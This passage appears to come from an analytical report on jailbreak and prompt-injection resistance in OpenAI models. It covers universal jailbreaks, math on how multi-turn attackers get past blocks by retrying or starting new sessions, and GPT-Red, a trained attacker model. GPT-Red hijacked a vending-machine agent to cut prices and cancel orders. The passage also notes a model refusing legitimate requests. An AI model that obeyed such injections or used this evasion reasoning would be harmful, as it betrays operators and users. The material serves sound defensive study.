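The Institute's experts also had experience with GPT-5.5, for which they had developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn agent tasks. GPT-5.6 had an extra layer of defence, but the experts still often needed only hours to jailbreak it.

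The extra protection may still have helped, since "within hours" is vague and the experts' access to the two systems may have differed. In the same month, FAR.AI's low-effort automated toolkit failed against GPT-5.6 Sol. The system seems good at keeping out casual attackers and much worse at keeping out experts with inside information. It is harder to say how well it would keep out a skilled criminal group, which falls somewhere between the two.

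### The arithmetic of long tasks

OpenAI focuses more on universal jailbreaks than on those that work for only one task. It argues that a hacker gets meaningful help only from an agent working over dozens to hundreds of turns. If each turn needs a separate jailbreak, OpenAI says, the model performs worse and the attacker's effort rises exponentially.

Suppose that breaking into the theatre's network takes 100 turns, and that each turn gets past the safeguards with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole run gets through is

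p¹⁰⁰

The attacker's chance of finishing is 37% if *p* is 0.99 and about 0.003% if *p* is 0.9. For an even chance, each turn needs to pass 99.3% of the time.

The cost of a low *p* depends on what happens after a block. If the attacker has to start again from the beginning, the average number of turns needed to get *n* in a row through is

(1/pⁿ − 1) / (1 − p)

If the attacker can reword the blocked message and carry on, the average is only *n*/*p*. For a task of 100 turns:

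| Chance that a turn passes | Chance that the whole run passes | Average turns if a block means starting again | Average turns if the attacker can retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 105 | 100 |
| 99% | 37% | 173 | 101 |
| 90% | 0.003% | about 376,000 | 111 |

The attacker's effort therefore rises exponentially only if a block ends the run. Attackers can often avoid that by saving their results and continuing in a new session, as the espionage group's software could. But an attacker who retries will still run into about eleven blocks before finishing at 90%, compared with one at 99%. If OpenAI restricts accounts after a handful of blocks, an attacker at 90% will probably lose theirs before the task is done.

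Attackers most want a universal jailbreak because it raises the chance that each turn will get past the safeguards. They search for it once and can then reuse it throughout the task and in later ones. With narrow jailbreaks, they have to search again at each new obstacle, usually while the safeguards are monitoring them.

Even a good universal jailbreak can fail on a long task. The one OpenAI tested achieved about 12% of its possible successes with the safeguards on. If a typical task took 200 tool calls and the blocks were independent, the chance of passing on each call would have been

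0.12^(1/200) ≈ 98.9%

Safeguards that caught only about one call in a hundred would then have stopped most of the tasks.

Real turns are not independent, however. If a jailbreak exploits a particular weakness and works on the first turn, it will probably work on the fiftieth. If nine runs in ten never trigger a safeguard and every turn in the tenth run does, the average chance of getting past the safeguards on a turn is still 90%, but the attacker finishes 90% of the time instead of 0.003%. OpenAI's test may have worked like this, with the safeguards always blocking some tasks and never blocking others. In that case, the estimate of 98.9% would be meaningless.

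Many turns also need no jailbreak, because during a break-in an agent may spend much of its time reading files and running ordinary commands that no safeguard would block. If only five of the hundred turns look suspicious, and each passes 90% of the time, the whole run succeeds 59% of the time.

The lack of independence can also help the defender. A monitor that reads a whole conversation has more evidence at turn 80 than at turn 1, so an attacker's chance of passing it may fall as the task goes on. The simple formula would overestimate the attacker's chance of success against such a system.

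OpenAI's point about performance has less support. Disguised requests had sharply lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a science exam, but OpenAI's best jailbreak lowered Sol's CyberGym score by only 0.6 percentage points, so a developer can't count on universal jailbreaks to make the model less useful.

### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

Six days after the system card, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described a model that the company had trained to attack other models. The 700,000-hour search looked for universal jailbreaks of a whole system, while GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections that work on the target model itself. OpenAI also counts direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, as prompt injections.

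GPT-Red works in a loop, like PAIR's attacker. PAIR uses a ready-made model, but OpenAI trained GPT-Red for the task, using about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs.

GPT-Red learns through self-play, training alongside a varied group of defending models in simulated scenarios. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a file or the text of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a genuine failure. A defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders get better at resisting familiar attacks, GPT-Red has to find new ones.

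OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers by recreating the indirect-attack competition described by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. GPT-Red had not been trained on these scenarios. OpenAI does not report how many attempts either side made or how long the people spent, so the gap may partly reflect unequal effort.

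In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, a crowd of people beat an automated search on similar tasks, but that search used a model with no special training in attacks. GPT-Red's result suggests that automated attackers have improved a great deal since then, even if their true lead is smaller than 84% to 13%.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent called. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. As with GCG on an open model, the failed practice attempts never appeared in the real system's logs.

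GPT-Red's main purpose is to help train other models. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's predecessors in training each main model since GPT-5.3, and used GPT-Red itself to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that outsiders can't use it.

After this training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. An early version of GPT-Red had also found a new type of direct attack that worked on GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time, but it works on Sol less than 10% of the time.

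The 0.05% figure comes from a test against the same attacker that supplied the training examples, where one would expect a model to look strongest. Like the Llama model trained to resist ActorAttack, Sol did worse against attacks from other sources. Gray Swan tested it on 1,810 indirect attacks from its competitions, and OpenAI reports an estimated 27% chance that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed. Some of the difference between the two figures comes from the repeated attempts and the use of indirect attacks, so the gap doesn't measure how much Sol had merely adapted to GPT-Red.

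### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on its risk scale, for cybersecurity. OpenAI had mostly strengthened the safeguards around GPT-5.6, but for Astra it put more work into the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

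The comparison probably overstates the improvement. Attacking models, including GPT-Red, wrote the test prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were likely to do badly. In one of the biology tests, Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. The 5.8% figure is a poor estimate of Sol's refusal rate in ordinary use, especially since these tests left out all the outer layers.

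Still, Astra seems to have learned to do more than recognise its training examples. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that could adapt over many turns, which had played no part in its training either. On Gray Swan's indirect attacks, the estimated chance of a success within fifteen attempts fell from 27% to 8.5%.

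A high refusal rate can also mean that a model is too cautious. GPT-6 Luna, a small model released later in September, refused 87.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, while the larger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

OpenAI also repeated its automated search on Astra with the safeguards in place. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, but this counts only the target's computing, so it isn't directly comparable with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6. Four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which excluded less serious jailbreaks and required an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour without badly weakening the model.

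By then, OpenAI had become more concerned about jailbreaks that work for only one task. Its plans for Astra still gave priority to universal methods, but they also covered any narrow jailbreak that enables an important step towards severe harm, and attackers who split a job across sessions, accounts and products. This change is sensible for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. When a model can do more in one step, the length of a task gives defenders less protection.

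OpenAI also changed its account enforcement. If it rates an account as higher risk, Astra refuses a wider range of that account's requests, and the monitors use more context. Someone who keeps retrying blocked turns should therefore have a lower chance of passing on later turns.

OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 on 17 November, showed that jailbreak resistance can also get worse. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying it changed how the models refuse high-risk requests after observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI also planned to limit the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group of approved users.

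GPT-6.2 improved greatly against at least one kind of attack, in which the attacker tries to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Someone could use that reasoning to train another model with similar abilities and no safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that an adaptive automated attacker succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with its updated safeguards.

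SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one layer failing while others held. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested several versions of the model with different safeguards. An early version without the outer biology classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although earlier models had refused more often in the same set-up. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the outer layers would probably have stopped these requests even if nobody had noticed the fault. But an attacker who got past the classifiers would have met very little resistance from the early version of the model.
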